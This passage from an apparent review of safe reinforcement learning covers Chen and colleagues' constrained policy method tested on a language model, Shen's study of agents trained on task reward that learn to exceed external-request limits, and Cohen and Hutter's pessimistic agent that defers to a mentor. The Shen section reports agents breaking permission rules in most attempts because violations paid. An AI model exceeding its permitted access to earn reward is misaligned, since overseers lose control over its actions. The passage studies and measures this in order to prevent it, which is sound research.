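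### Safe updates in a small problem and a language model

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that also works without a reward model. They used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. None of ZO-LBPG's policies, not even the exploratory ones, broke a constraint, while about two thirds of ZPGPD-HF's did. However, ZPGPD-HF came closer to the best reward.

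These runs test the algorithm's design but not the theorem, because they must have used much smaller error allowances than the theorem's formula gives. In the setting with less noise, the algorithm judged 2,048 responses per update. For that number of responses, the formula gives an allowance of more than 40 at any confidence level, far larger than the starting margins of between 0.26 and 0.52.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, but trained only eight added parameters. The table gives the results over three random seeds.

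| Method | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | None | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG improved it roughly two thirds as much as the primal-dual method did. A run that optimized only helpfulness brought the margin to about −0.9.

Chen and colleagues used 256 simulated evaluators instead of people. The evaluators' answers depended on the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF work. A full run of 300 updates used about 157 million simulated judgements, far more than a developer could collect from people. The cost model also measured safety, so the experiment could not reveal any harm that this model fails to detect.

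### Learning to respect permissions

Whether an agent's use of tools is harmful often depends on whether it had permission, rather than on the action itself. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent could do the required work within the rules but earned more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completed jobs using local computation and a limited number of external requests. Requests over the limit still produced real work, so a reward that accurately measured work also rewarded the agent for exceeding the limit.

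Shen trained a model with four billion parameters, either on the task reward alone or on

task reward − λ · I,

where I is 1 if the agent broke any rule during the episode and 0 otherwise. An agent could not cancel an earlier violation by behaving correctly later. The penalty makes compliance the best strategy only if λ exceeds the extra reward from the most profitable violation. Shen set λ to 1.

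The following results come from 48 attempts per model under restricted permission. A task counts as safely completed if the agent reaches the minimum goal without breaking a rule at any point.

| Training | Safe completion | Any violation | Amount of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.9% | 27.1% | 0.675 |
| Task reward only | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0.908 |
| Task reward with penalty | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.689 |

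Training on the task reward alone made the agent both more productive and less safe. Adding the penalty removed most violations, and the agent still did slightly more work than the base model. When the permission was wider, the safety-trained agent used it and scored 0.965, compared with 0.834 for the base model, so it had not simply learned to avoid external requests. The training also carried over to new tasks in which the evidence required for approval changed along the way. On these tasks, safe completion was 89.1 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent after task-only training.

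This is evidence of improvement, but not a guarantee of safety. Four violations in 48 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, even if the attempts were independent. The agent must also break rules during training to learn from the penalty, so the developer needs an environment where breaking them does no harm.

OpenAI plans to repair tasks that reward cheating, but repairing most of them may not be enough. Shen also found that when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the agent still committed profitable violations in 97.9 per cent of its attempts at the request task after 128 updates.

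### Which assumptions are missing

The theorems for small problems assume a cost that the agent can measure. Shen could check every rule because the environments recorded all the relevant actions. On a real network, someone would have to anticipate each kind of harm and recognise it when it happened. An agent that exploits an unknown fault in the network may incur no cost under the developer's definition.

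A known safe starting policy is also hard to find. Chen and colleagues suggest using a model that has already trained on examples of good responses and meets every threshold. But in Shen's tests, the base model broke a rule in more than a quarter of its restricted attempts, even though the instructions stated the rules, so a model like it could not serve as a baseline policy for a strict limit. A policy that is safe when it only answers questions may become unsafe when it gains access to tools.

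The theory also requires calibrated uncertainty. ZO-LBPG derives its error allowances from repeated human judgements and an assumed rule for how people answer. Adding evaluators reduces the error from random disagreement, but if they all overlook the same danger, the error allowance shrinks around the wrong value.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an agent that can avoid a catastrophe without a definition of it. The agent starts with a large collection of possible world models and gives each one a probability, which it updates as it observes the world. It then takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fraction β, and follows the policy

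argmax over π of min over the selected models ν of V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν. The agent thus plans for the worst among the models it takes seriously. ActSafe also uses the worst plausible model for costs, but this agent is pessimistic about reward as well and has no separate cost.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. An untried action has a value of 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while a familiar action has a value of 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the untried action. With β = 0.98, it considers all three and takes the familiar one.

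Such an agent would explore very little, so it can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that recognising it takes no more computation than the agent's class of models allows. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

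(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the initial probability of a particular model. This model matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its selection, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor.

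The designer doesn't have to describe E, but must trust the mentor not to cause it. The theorem doesn't protect against repeating a disaster that has already happened. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk of causing E to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period could raise the true model's probability and lower the β required. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent needs to match the mentor or how often it asks before then. The agent's models must also include the true world, and a collection broad enough to make that likely is too large for any computer to search. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an idealised design that could inspire practical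 approximations, which would need their own evidence of safety.
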